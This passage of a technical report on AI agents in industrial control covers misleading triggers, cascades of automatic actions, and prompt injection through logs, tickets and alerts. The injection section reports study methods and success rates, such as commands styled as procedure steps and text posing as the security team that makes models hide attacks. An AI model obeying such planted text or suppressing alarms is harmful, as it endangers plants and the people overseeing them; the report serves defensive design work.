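| Misleading health check | A working pump fails a test because its network connection isn't ready | Software takes the pump out of service |
| Stale data | The agent reads a level of 5.5 m from ten minutes ago | It drains a tank that is already back to normal |
| Falsified measurement | An intruder changes the reading from 5.0 m to 5.5 m | The agent drains a tank that was at its setpoint |
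| Suppressed alarm | Someone disables the high-level alarm and never restores it | Nobody responds to the rising water |
| Text taken for an instruction | A maintenance note tells its reader to ignore high levels | A language model obeys the note |

A broken sensor can give the same reading as one an intruder has falsified. Sensors break at random moments and usually one at a time, but an intruder can choose the moment and alter several readings so that they agree.

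### Health checks in the AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, part of Amazon's cloud computing service, AWS, failed in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two cases in which automation acted on wrong information.

The outage began with stale data. Several copies of a program independently updated the network addresses of a database service. Before applying a new list of addresses, each copy checked once that its list was newer than the one in force. One copy ran into long delays after its check, and in the meantime another copy applied a newer list. The slow copy's check was now out of date, and it overwrote part of the newer list with its old one. The faster copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old list as obsolete, which removed every address for the service in that region. Engineers had to repair the records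 by hand. The software needed to repeat the check when it wrote the list, just as a plant agent needs to check the tank again before its command takes effect.

The misleading health checks came hours later, in the load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over many servers. A separate system regularly tests the load balancers' nodes and the servers behind them, and removes any that fail. That morning, AWS had a backlog of network settings to send out, and the testing system put new servers into service before their settings had fully arrived. Some tests therefore failed on healthy equipment. The next test often passed, so the automation kept removing working capacity and putting it back.

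The alternating results also overloaded the testing system. Its tests ran late, and the delays triggered a larger response that took capacity out of service across whole zones of the region. Customers had connection errors wherever the remaining capacity was too small for the traffic.

The trigger here was a failed test, and the system should have treated the new servers as not yet ready and left the rest alone. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., 82 minutes after the connection errors began. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, which let all the healthy nodes return to service and resolved the errors. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m. Requiring several failed tests in a row, like an alarm's delay timer, might have filtered out some of the alternating results, but it would not have corrected the tests themselves.

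During the same outage, one trigger failed to fire. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-data system whenever that system's responses failed. The system still responded, but with invalid data, so the bypass never started and the site locked out legitimate users. A plant fallback that takes over when a sensor's signal disappears would likewise do nothing if the sensor kept reporting 5.0 m.

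### Safety shutdowns in the Triton intrusion

In 2017, intruders put the Triton malware on the controllers that carry out safety trips at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute. E&E News names the plant as Petro Rabigh, but *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) says that nobody had confidently identified the victim.

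The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* describes an indictment alleging that the malware's designers meant to disable the safety system while everything appeared normal. Instead, the malware caused two emergency shutdowns.

The first shutdown came on a Saturday evening in June 2017. According to E&E News, specialists from Schneider Electric, the controller's manufacturer, tested it on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. Julian Gutmanis, who investigated the second shutdown, says in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) that the June investigation covered mechanical and engineering causes but not computer security. The investigators blamed a malfunction, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network.

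At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems stopped part of the plant again, while engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual. This time the malware had affected six controllers instead of one. In a wider investigation afterward, investigators found unusual network traffic and then the attack tools on an engineering workstation. Gutmanis says each outage lasted about a week.

Jeffries and colleagues report that the shutdown began when a validation check on the controllers' code failed. The FBI traces the anomaly to bugs in the malware. The trips were spurious judging by the plant's temperatures and pressures, but they were still the correct response because its safety controllers might not have worked in an emergency. The June trip came without an explanation that would have led staff to call a security team.

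An AI agent asked to diagnose the June shutdown could easily have made the same mistake as the people. It would have found normal process readings and one faulty controller, which would suggest replacing the controller and restarting. An agent should therefore not be allowed to reset a safety trip, especially one that no process measurement can explain.

The discovery also depended heavily on luck, since better malware might not have tripped anything. The physical key switch that puts a controller in "program" mode would have been a more dependable trigger. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in that mode. The FBI recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is in the program position.

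### Control over when an agent acts, and when it doesn't

An event-triggered agent starts as soon as its condition appears to be true, so anyone who can produce that condition can choose when it starts, even without access to the agent itself. They might choose a shift change or a time when the plant has little spare capacity. An outsider who falsifies a reading for a time-triggered agent has to wait for its next scheduled check.

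False events can also prevent an agent from responding to real ones. A steady stream of them could keep a slow agent fully occupied. If the agent has a limit on its calls, false events can use up those calls before a real fault occurs.

A trigger that fails to fire can do as much harm as one that fires falsely, and it is harder to notice. A pump that speeds up for no reason attracts attention within minutes, but a disabled trip looks the same as one that has had no reason to fire. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security quotes a US government analysis of the Triton malware, which found that a degraded safety system does not by itself disrupt a healthy process, but that Triton could be very damaging in combination with other malware that does. Suppose the tank needs its overflow trip about once in ten years. If someone disables the trip and nobody notices for a year, there is about a 10% chance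 that the water will overflow in that time.

Staff can detect a silent failure by producing a harmless test event at irregular times and confirming that the trigger fires and the right message arrives. The test has to start at the sensor, because a message sent straight to the agent would succeed even if the sensor had failed.

Outsiders can often write part of the data that an agent reads. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates intrusions, assumes that attackers' words will appear in the agent's logs, because anyone who sends a request to a server chooses some of the text that the server records. In a plant, contractors write maintenance tickets, suppliers write delivery notes, and technicians type names into a sensor's settings.

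False data can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues manipulated the monitoring data that agents use to run computer systems. *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that this could lead the agents to make harmful repairs, such as replacing a program with an older version that had a known weakness. In a plant, a false record of pump failures could similarly lead an agent to switch to a pump in worse condition.

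### Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

Prompt injection is an attack in which a language model receives text as data but follows it as an instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse". A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, whereas a conventional trigger only compares a number with a limit and can't follow written instructions.

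Three studies from 2026 measured how often text planted in the kinds of records that wake an agent can manipulate it. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid commands in cloud logs and error reports given to agents that could run repairs. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) used tickets, alerts and messages from computer network management. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested whether text inside security logs could make a model overlook the attack recorded in the same logs.

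| Study | Test | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 32 altered records, 8 models, 5 trials each | Agents ran the hidden command in 0% to 86% of trials, depending on the model | 0% to 30% when told not to carry out repairs |
| Shayoni and colleagues | 80 altered records, 3 small models | Unsafe action in 82.5% of cases | 10% to 26% with better prompts or a second model; 0 of 240 with a check of approval records |
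| Pandey and Bhujang | 120 altered logs in each of 48 conditions, 1 model | Up to 68% of attacks labelled harmless; up to 96% of summaries misled | Average success down from 26.6% to 11.8% |

In Shah's tests, Llama 3.3 70B ran the hidden command in 86% of trials, GPT-4o in 53% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The wording of the command also mattered, as GPT-4o always resisted one crude attempt but always obeyed a command that looked like a step from a standard procedure. Microsoft's commercial filter for prompt injection detected only 1 of the 32 altered records and Google's detected none, though both recognised the same text once Shah removed the log around it.

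Some agents ran dangerous commands even without an attacker. Llama did so in 44% of trials on ten kinds of harmless record, including records of repairs that staff had already finished. A plant agent with this weakness might read last month's entry about draining a tank and drain the tank again.

Pandey and Bhujang's study is the best evidence on attacks going unreported. Commands to ignore its instructions never got the model to label an attack harmless, but text presented as coming from the security team succeeded 68% of the time. The misled summaries usually omitted the attack or played it down and rarely called it harmless, so a program that searched summaries for wrong verdicts would have missed nearly all of them. With the strongest defence, the average success rate was 11.8%, but this makes the defence look more effective than it was because it includes two kinds of attack that hardly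 ever worked. For the two that did work, the average success rate fell from about 51% to 24%.

All these models are older than today's leading ones, which may resist such attacks better. Even a low success rate offers weak protection when an outsider can try repeatedly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran no hidden commands in 160 trials, but its true rate could still be 2.3%. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 30 independent attempts.

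None of the three studies concerned OT, but related work comes closer to industrial equipment. According to *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), most industrial language-model tools read existing documents to produce new ones, so hidden text in one document could affect later technical work, and no earlier research had directly studied such attacks. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) placed text among a robot's observations while leaving its task unchanged. The text didn't pass through a camera that might misread it, so the success rates are upper bounds. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) uses industrial controllers, but to defend against an AI agent. A decoy plant feeds data to an attacker's agent to make it reveal information. The paper treats the values in a controller's memory as a way to steer an agent. These studies suggest that the weakness isn't confined to office software, but they don't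 give an attack success rate for an agent that runs a plant.

### A consistency check on the tank

A physical consistency check compares measurements that have to agree because of how the process works. In the tank, the level can change only if more water enters than leaves, or the reverse. Over an interval t, the mismatch r is:

r = (h₂ − h₁) − (Q_in − Q_out) · t / A

Here h₁ and h₂ are the level readings at the start and end, Q_in and Q_out are the average measured flows, and A is the tank's floor area. The steam doesn't count as inflow because it stays inside its coil.

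Suppose the floor area is 2 m², so 20 litres raise the level by 1 cm. In normal operation, 6 litres a second flow in and out. With the inlet valve stuck open, 16 litres a second flow in.

The mismatch is never exactly zero, because every instrument has some error. If each flow meter is typically wrong by 0.1 litres a second, the two together add an error of about 0.4 cm over a minute. Two level readings with a typical error of 0.2 cm each add about 0.3 cm. The combined error is about 0.5 cm, so a limit of 1.5 cm, three times that error, would rarely give a false alarm.

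| Situation, over one minute | Change in level reading | Change expected from flows | Mismatch r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve stuck open, all sensors working | +30 cm | +30 cm | 0 cm |
| Inlet valve stuck open, level sensor frozen | 0 cm | +30 cm | −30 cm |
| False jump from 5.0 m to 5.5 m | +50 cm | −18 cm | +68 cm |
| Leak of 1 mm a minute, held level by the loop | 0 cm | +0.1 cm | −0.1 cm |

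The first case is a real emergency, and the check confirms it. In the second, the high-level trigger does not fire, but the check fires after a minute, which leaves 140 seconds before the water reaches 6.0 m. In the third, the level loop closes the inlet valve in response to the false reading, so the real level is falling. If the agent also ran the pump fast for 100 seconds, the water would drop from 5.0 m to 3.7 m. The check gives a good reason to block that command.

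The leak is far too small to detect, and a longer interval wouldn't help if the flow meters' errors are constant, because the resulting error in volume grows as fast as the leaked volume. A slow falsification can go undetected for the same reason. If the level reading drifts above the real level by 1 cm a minute, the loop keeps the reading at 5.0 m by letting the real level fall. The mismatch stays below the limit, but after 50 minutes the water is half a metre too low.

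The check also can't identify which of the three instruments is wrong, and it passes any set of false readings that agree with one another. An intruder who controls the PLC that carries all three signals could produce such a set, so at least one measurement needs to reach the check without going through that PLC. *IstGPT* (2026) applies the same kind of consistency check to larger plants, using a detector that learns the relationships between many sensors. Engineers then don't have to write every equation, but a learned relationship is harder to inspect than a water balance.

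### Authentication and separate approval

Authentication protects an event on its way to the agent. The sensor or its controller attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code doesn't match. Adding a counter to each message lets the receiver reject old copies too.

A signature proves who sent a message but not whether the message is true. A sensor frozen at 5.0 m would still sign its readings correctly. The failed tests at AWS were genuine results from the right system, and a genuine log can contain text written by a stranger. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends two further checks: comparing the events a source sent with those that arrived, and investigating any single source that accounts for most of the bad reports.

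Designers can also keep instructions out of the data. A sensor event needs only a few fixed fields, such as the sensor's number, value, unit and time, none of which has room for a sentence. Maintenance notes are harder to restrict because they need free text to be useful. A separate model with no access to controls could read the note and choose from a short list of findings. This prevents hidden text from reaching the acting agent but doesn't ensure that the finding is right. When Pandey and Bhujang restricted their model to a few fixed labels, false claims of authority still caused it to label 33% of attacks harmless.

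Permission to act is safer in a separate system that the text an agent reads can't alter. In Shayoni and colleagues' study, a check allowed a network change only if an official record listed the same change, device and time window. None of the 240 attacks succeeded, but the design made that result close to guaranteed because the attackers could write tickets but couldn't edit the records. The more useful finding is that the check still allowed every approved change, while an outright ban on such changes blocked them all. An attacker who could edit the records would defeat the check. It also doesn't help when an agent has been persuaded not to raise an alarm, because the agent then makes no request that the check could refuse.

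*Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* (Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues) combines several of these measures in a simulated group of small nuclear reactors. Fixed rules screen inputs for attempts to manipulate the agents, and the agents can't change the target equipment without explicit authorisation.

### Independent confirmation and limits on removal

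Before a consequential action, the PLC can require a second measurement that doesn't share the first one's sensor, wiring or software. For the tank, it might run the pump at full speed only if a separate level sensor also reads above 5.4 m. A failure of the second sensor, or an attack on it, would then block the action, so the designer has to decide in advance what happens when the two measurements disagree. The safe state chosen for the tank's stop command also works here, whichever reading is right. A safety trip shouldn't wait for an agent to confirm it.

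Some safeguards don't depend on data. Jeffries and colleagues recommend physical barriers, such as pressure relief valves and spill containment walls, and safety logic built from relays, which carries less risk of a cyberattack. An overflow pipe on the tank would work even if the level sensor gave a false reading.

A cap on automatic removal limits the damage when other defences fail. After the outage, AWS announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. Suppose a plant has ten cooling pumps and needs six, and software switches off any pump that fails a test. If a faulty test fails each healthy pump 30% of the time, independently of the others, there is a 15% chance that one round of tests will switch off five or more pumps, leaving too few running. If the fault affects every test at once, the plant could lose all ten. A cap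 of three would keep at least seven running in either case.

If five pumps really are faulty, the cap on shutdowns keeps two of them running, and a pump with a damaged bearing may destroy itself. But when many machines appear to fail at once, a fault in the test is often a more likely explanation than separate breakdowns. When the software reaches the cap, it should therefore call a person, who can look at one of the pumps before anyone switches off another.

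## Cascades of automatic actions

In a cascade, one automatic action creates the condition that triggers the next. This can happen even when every sensor is accurate and every device follows its rule. A cap can stop one program from switching off too many pumps, but it does not limit what other programs do in response.

### Four ways one action triggers another

Actions can affect each other through the physical process. Suppose an agent speeds up the tank's pump to fill an urgent order. The level loop lets in cold water to replace what the pump removes, and the temperature drops below a limit, which triggers a second agent to raise the temperature setpoint. The two agents exchanged no messages, so a message log would not show the connection.

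Devices that share a threshold can act together. Suppose ten such tanks draw steam from one boiler, and each has a copy of the same agent, which cuts its tank's steam by 10 kg an hour when the boiler pressure falls below 6.0 bar. If the boiler is 20 kg an hour short, two cuts would be enough, but all ten agents act and cut 100 kg an hour. The pressure then climbs, and if the agents also share an upper limit, they all restore their steam together and the cycle starts again.

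A device that shuts down can also shift its load onto its neighbours. Suppose three pumps, each able to move 100 litres a second, share a flow of 240 litres a second, so each carries 80. If one trips, the other two have to carry 120 each, and their overload protection trips them as well. If the total flow were 180 litres a second, the same failure would leave each remaining pump with 90, and the cascade would not start.

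Power lines can also fail in cascades. On 8 September 2011, an 11-minute disturbance led to a blackout in the Pacific Southwest (FERC and NERC, 2012). According to course material from PDHonline, the loss of one major line immediately pushed its power onto lower-voltage routes, overloading three transformers. The same line had tripped two months earlier without causing a cascade, but this time it failed on a hot day at peak demand, with little local generation. In the August 2003 blackout, power shifted from failed lines around Cleveland and Akron onto lines to the west and east, and the grid lost more than 508 generating units at 265 plants, according to PDHonline.

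Agents can trigger each other through messages. If one agent writes that a pump is faulty, a second may plan around the fault and a third may order a replacement. An operator who reads all three agents' messages could mistake them for independent reports of the fault.

### How large a cascade becomes

A simple branching model describes how a cascade grows. Suppose each action causes n further actions on average. One initial action causes n more, these cause n² more, and so on, so the expected total is:

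1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n), for n below 1

The expected total is 2 when n is 0.5 and 10 when n is 0.9. Small increases in n have a large effect near 1, and raising n from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the expected total to 20. When n is 1 or more, the expected total has no finite bound. A real plant has a limited number of devices, so the cascade stops when too few are left to sustain it.

Cascades can vary widely around the average. The table assumes that the number of further actions follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events.

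| n | Expected total | Cascades that stop after the first action | Cascades with more than ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 17% |
| 1.0 | No finite bound | 37% | 25% |

Even at n = 0.9, the most common outcome is that nothing further happens, so a plant could run for months close to the limit without obvious warning.

The model's most serious omission is simultaneous firing. Suppose 100 devices each have a 1% chance of disconnecting during a voltage dip. If they respond independently, an average of one disconnects per dip, and the chance that more than five disconnect is about 1 in 2,000. If they all have the same setting and 1% of dips cross it, the average is still one, but all 100 disconnect together in 1% of dips. In both cases n is zero, because no device triggered another.

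The model also treats n as constant. In practice, each action can leave less spare capacity for the next, which raises n as the cascade proceeds, while ordinary controllers may counteract a disturbance and lower n. The model leaves out timing, so it can't show whether a person would have time to intervene. It also counts the loss of a small pump and a large power station equally.

### The loss of data-centre load in Virginia

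Around 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid in Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* attributes most of the loss to two automatic systems, each operating as configured.

The first belonged to a 230 kV power line. A lightning arrester, which protects a line from voltage surges, failed and caused a permanent fault. The line's protection disconnected it within 42 milliseconds and then tried to reconnect it, since many line faults are temporary. Each end made three attempts, the first simultaneously and the other two at staggered times, so the failed arrester caused six faults in 82 seconds, including the original one. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for no more than 66 milliseconds.

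The second system was in the data centres. Their backup supplies take over during a voltage dip, and those with batteries usually return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch to backup power until a person reconnects them to the grid. NERC (2025) called this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy in a presentation.

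When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW disconnected and stayed off for hours. (NERC's text links this dip to the third attempt to reconnect the line, but its table of events lists it as the second attempt at one end.) The grid then had too much power. Its frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above normal, so operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting it.

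Longer waits between attempts might have prevented most of this. About 15 seconds passed between the line's first and second attempts, and about 60 seconds between its second and third. If both waits had been just over 60 seconds, no one-minute period would have contained three dips, and the counters would not have reached their limit. However, the line would have stayed out of service longer whenever a temporary fault outlasted the first attempt.

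NERC also warns about reconnection. If all the data centres had reconnected at once, the grid would have faced a sudden shortage instead of a surplus. Reconnecting 1,260 MW at 50 MW a minute would take about 25 minutes, but someone has to coordinate the process, because each operator can see only its own site.

The branching model better fits a larger event two years later. PJM, which operates the grid in the region, reports that another 230 kV line failed in Northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The loss of their load raised the voltage, which caused a second group to disconnect another 1,099 MW. The second wave was 0.37 times the size of the first. If each later wave had kept this ratio to the one before it, the total would have reached about 4,700 MW, but the cascade ended after the second wave. PJM gives the total as about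 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of the two waves.

Most of the 2026 loss still came in the first wave, when many sites responded to one fault. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, the data-centre engineer Shalin Savalia blames the industry's habit of copying designs between sites, which gives thousands of devices similar settings. Savalia recommends removing the counting schemes and matching the remaining settings to the way utilities reconnect their lines. This would let disturbances reach further into the buildings, where some existing equipment could not tolerate them.

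### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. In most large blackouts, lines overload and trip one after another (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). In this one, generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and each disconnection raised it further.

The mechanism depends on reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When such a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

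The table follows the sequence in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation by the association of European grid operators. Some details come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power and voltage oscillate in two episodes. Operators reduce exports and reconnect lines, which calms the oscillations but raises the voltage. |
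| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect, and the whole system collapses within seconds. |

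Albustami and Taha (2025) explain in *The Iberian Blackout* when one plant's automatic disconnection, or trip, causes another. Each plant has a protective relay that disconnects it when the voltage at the relay passes a limit. Albustami and Taha divide the voltage rise that an event causes at a relay by the margin left below that relay's limit. If a trip raises the voltage at a neighbour's relay by 3 kV and only 2 kV of margin remains, the ratio is 1.5. The neighbour will also trip unless the rise ends or other equipment lowers the voltage before the relay's delay runs out.

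Each trip reduces the margins of the plants that remain, so n tends to rise during the cascade. The timing fits this explanation, since the second large loss came 19 seconds after the first and the third began only a second later.

During the collapse, overvoltage protection disconnected generators. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that some units had limits below the required voltage and that at least ten disconnections did not comply with the requirements. Some plants also tripped instantly, without a delay that would have let a brief voltage peak pass. The relays may have operated as configured, but their settings were wrong for the grid.

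Where relays measured voltage also mattered. When the Granada transformer tripped on overvoltage protection, its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, within the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV. Albustami and Taha explain that a relay may measure the voltage on the other side of a transformer, where it can exceed the limit while the main grid still looks normal. Spain also allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, but some generators had to stay connected only up to that voltage, so even correct settings left little or no margin.

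Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which helps if the grid has too little generation. But the grid also had a voltage problem, and disconnecting load can raise the voltage. The protection on the lines to France helped the rest of Europe by separating the failing system before the disturbance could spread further.

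The investigators' simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. At 12:32, operators had connected only about 58% of the available capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some reactors during the earlier oscillations, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. According to the final report, manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. A language-model agent like the one on the two-heater rig, which took 34 seconds on average to answer, would have had time for one response at most.

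The investigation didn't establish the cause of most of the trips in the 928 MW group. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the final report as saying that some owners had no fault records and that many clocks were not accurate enough to determine the exact order of events. Investigating a cascade among agents will require synchronised clocks and a record of why each agent acted.

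### A trading pause in the 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, a program selling E-Mini futures, contracts based on the S&P 500 share index, helped cause a sudden crash in US markets. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders first bought the contracts and then sold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

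In the branching model, n depends on how much trading follows each contract the program sells. At 9%, n reaches 1 when each contract sold leads to about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. The program's speed limit rose with the trading it was helping to create, which a fixed limit on contracts per minute would have prevented.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised. The pause broke the loop even though the selling program that had fed it continued until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

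The five-second pause did not solve every problem. A second shortage of buyers developed in other parts of the market at about the same time, and an official advisory committee later said that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A pause is easier to use in a market than in a plant, because prices on an exchange stop changing when trading stops, while a tank with a stuck inlet valve continues to fill.

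### Errors that spread between language-model agents

No published investigation has documented language-model agents causing a cascade in operational technology. The evidence comes from experiments in which agents exchange text, and two studies from 2026 had nearly opposite results.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six software frameworks for groups of agents. They planted one false statement, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the first agent's instructions and measured how many agents repeated or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually did, even in some groups that included a reviewer.

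How far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. In two of the frameworks, a supervisor exchanged messages with all the workers. An error that began with the supervisor reached 100% of the agents, but one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Errors corrected at step 2 had affected 1.0 rounds of work on average, compared with 3.9 rounds for those corrected at step 6.

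Xie and colleagues derive a condition for an error to grow in its early stages:

βρ > δ

Here β is the probability that a message from an agent with the error causes its reader to adopt the error in that round. The density of connections between agents is ρ, which is 3 if every agent reads the messages of three others. Agents abandon the error at a rate of δ per round. An agent with the error passes it to about βρ others per round and keeps it for about 1/δ rounds, so βρ/δ plays the role of n.

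In groups where all agents exchange messages, the fitted values were 0.37 for β and 0.025 for δ. With a ρ of 3, n would be about 44. Such a small group would run out of agents almost immediately, but the high value reflects how rarely they corrected the error. The condition does not cover a chain in which messages travel only one way. In such a chain, ρ is zero because no message returns to an earlier agent, but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

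In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran their main experiment without planting any errors. They built 500 chains of two or three agents, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B, and gave them questions from ten fields. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an improved one. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed or changed some correct material along with the errors.

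The difference probably comes from how the errors entered. Jamshidi and colleagues asked each agent to improve an answer that might contain mistakes. Xie and colleagues put the false statement in an agent's instructions, which models normally treat as reliable. When they inserted a false claim as a plain message, it reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs in most of their tests. Both situations could occur in a plant, where an agent may treat another agent's diagnosis as a suggestion but a shared equipment list as fact.

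Neither experiment closely resembles a control system, because the agents had no sensors, moved no equipment and worked under no physical deadline. Sensors could make a plant safer than these groups, since a flow reading can show that a report of a stopped pump is false. But a plant also connects agents through water, steam and electricity, so errors could still spread even if they were stopped from spreading through messages. The studies can help decide which messages to check first, such as those from a supervising agent, but they can't supply a value of n for a plant.

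### Delays, thresholds and rate limits

Designers can limit a cascade in several ways, but nearly all of them also slow the response to a real emergency. In the example of the ten tanks that share a boiler, two cuts are enough for a shortage of 20 kg an hour, but a shortage of 100 kg an hour requires all ten. Suppose that with any of these limits in place, an agent acts only if the pressure is still falling, and that the gauge takes 10 seconds to register a cut.

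| Brake | Agents that act in the small shortage | Time until all ten act in the large shortage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Seconds |
| Random delay of up to 5 minutes | 2.3 on average | 4.5 minutes on average |
| Different limits, from 6.0 down to 5.1 bar | 2 | 5.7 minutes if the pressure first falls by 0.5 bar a minute |
| Shared limit of two cuts a minute | 2 | 4 minutes |

A random delay is easy to add because the agents don't need to communicate. It works only if each agent checks the process again after waiting, and if the effect of one action usually becomes visible before the next. Otherwise, all ten agents still act, just later. Staggering can also add disturbances. In Virginia, the two ends of the line staggered their later attempts, so the fault caused six voltage dips instead of the four it would have caused if they had made every attempt together.

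Different thresholds let the response grow with the problem. If the pressure falls quickly, more agents act sooner. But the tank with the highest limit loses steam every time, unless the operators rotate the limits, and the boiler has to tolerate 5.1 bar. The gauges also need errors well below 0.1 bar, or the agents will act in the wrong order or together. Different thresholds are safe only within the range that the equipment and the wider system can tolerate. In Spain, some generators had lower limits than the rules allowed, and this variation weakened the grid.

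A rate limit restricts the number or size of changes in a given time. The agents need a shared limit, because ten agents that each have a minimum inter-event time of ten minutes can still all act in the same second. A shared limit needs a central program, which can fail. Rate limits give sensors time to register earlier actions and people time to intervene, but they don't lower n by themselves. An agent that keeps misreading the situation will still make mistakes, only more slowly.

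None of these brakes should apply to a safety trip, which has to act as soon as its own conditions are met.

### Locks

A lock lets only one agent at a time act on whatever it covers. If it covers only the pump, one agent could still speed up the pump while another opens the inlet valve. Since both affect the water level, the lock should cover every device that can change the level.

The lock makes agents wait. If an agent crashes while holding it, the others can't act until it expires. With the inlet valve stuck open and the water rising by 0.5 cm a second, a 60-second expiry time would allow a rise of 30 cm. A shorter expiry time could end the lock while a slow model is still working, so the PLC also has to reject commands from any agent whose lock has expired.

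Two agents can block each other when each holds a lock the other needs. If one has locked the level and is waiting for the temperature, while the other has locked the temperature and is waiting for the level, neither can continue. Designers can prevent this by making every agent request locks in the same order, for example level before temperature. An agent that at first needs to change only the temperature may then have to lock the level too, in case it needs it later, which keeps other agents waiting.

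### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker here is a rule that suspends automatic actions when too many occur in a short time, as the exchange's safeguard did in 2010. The branching model can help set the limit. A breaker that trips after ten actions in one cascade would interrupt 1% of cascades at n = 0.5 and 17% at n = 0.9. If the breaker often interrupts harmless activity, n may be too high, and raising the limit would hide the problem.

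A breaker for the ten tanks could return control to the ordinary temperature loops and call an operator. Its main disadvantage is that a real emergency also causes many actions, so the breaker may remove the agents just when they are useful. AWS's engineers accepted a similar risk when they switched off automatic failover during the 2025 outage.

A breaker can also become part of a cascade. The data centres' dip counters acted as breakers by stopping the load from switching back and forth between the grid and backup power. This was reasonable for each building, but across the grid many breakers with the same limit opened together and stayed open until people closed them. Breakers on a group of agents therefore need either different limits or a central coordinator, as well as a planned order for returning to service.

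Xie and colleagues used software as a breaker for messages. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If it finds a contradiction, it returns the message to the agent for correction. After a set number of failed attempts, it removes the contradictory claim and lets the rest through. In tests with planted errors, this and related checks kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. But the checks take time, and an outdated confirmed claim could cause the software to block a true report.

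### Testing agents together

An agent that passes every test on its own can still cause a cascade when it runs with others. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so engineers can't test every combination in every state of the plant. Instead, they can connect all the agents to one simulation, trigger one action at a time and count the further actions that follow directly. The average number per starting action is an estimate of n.

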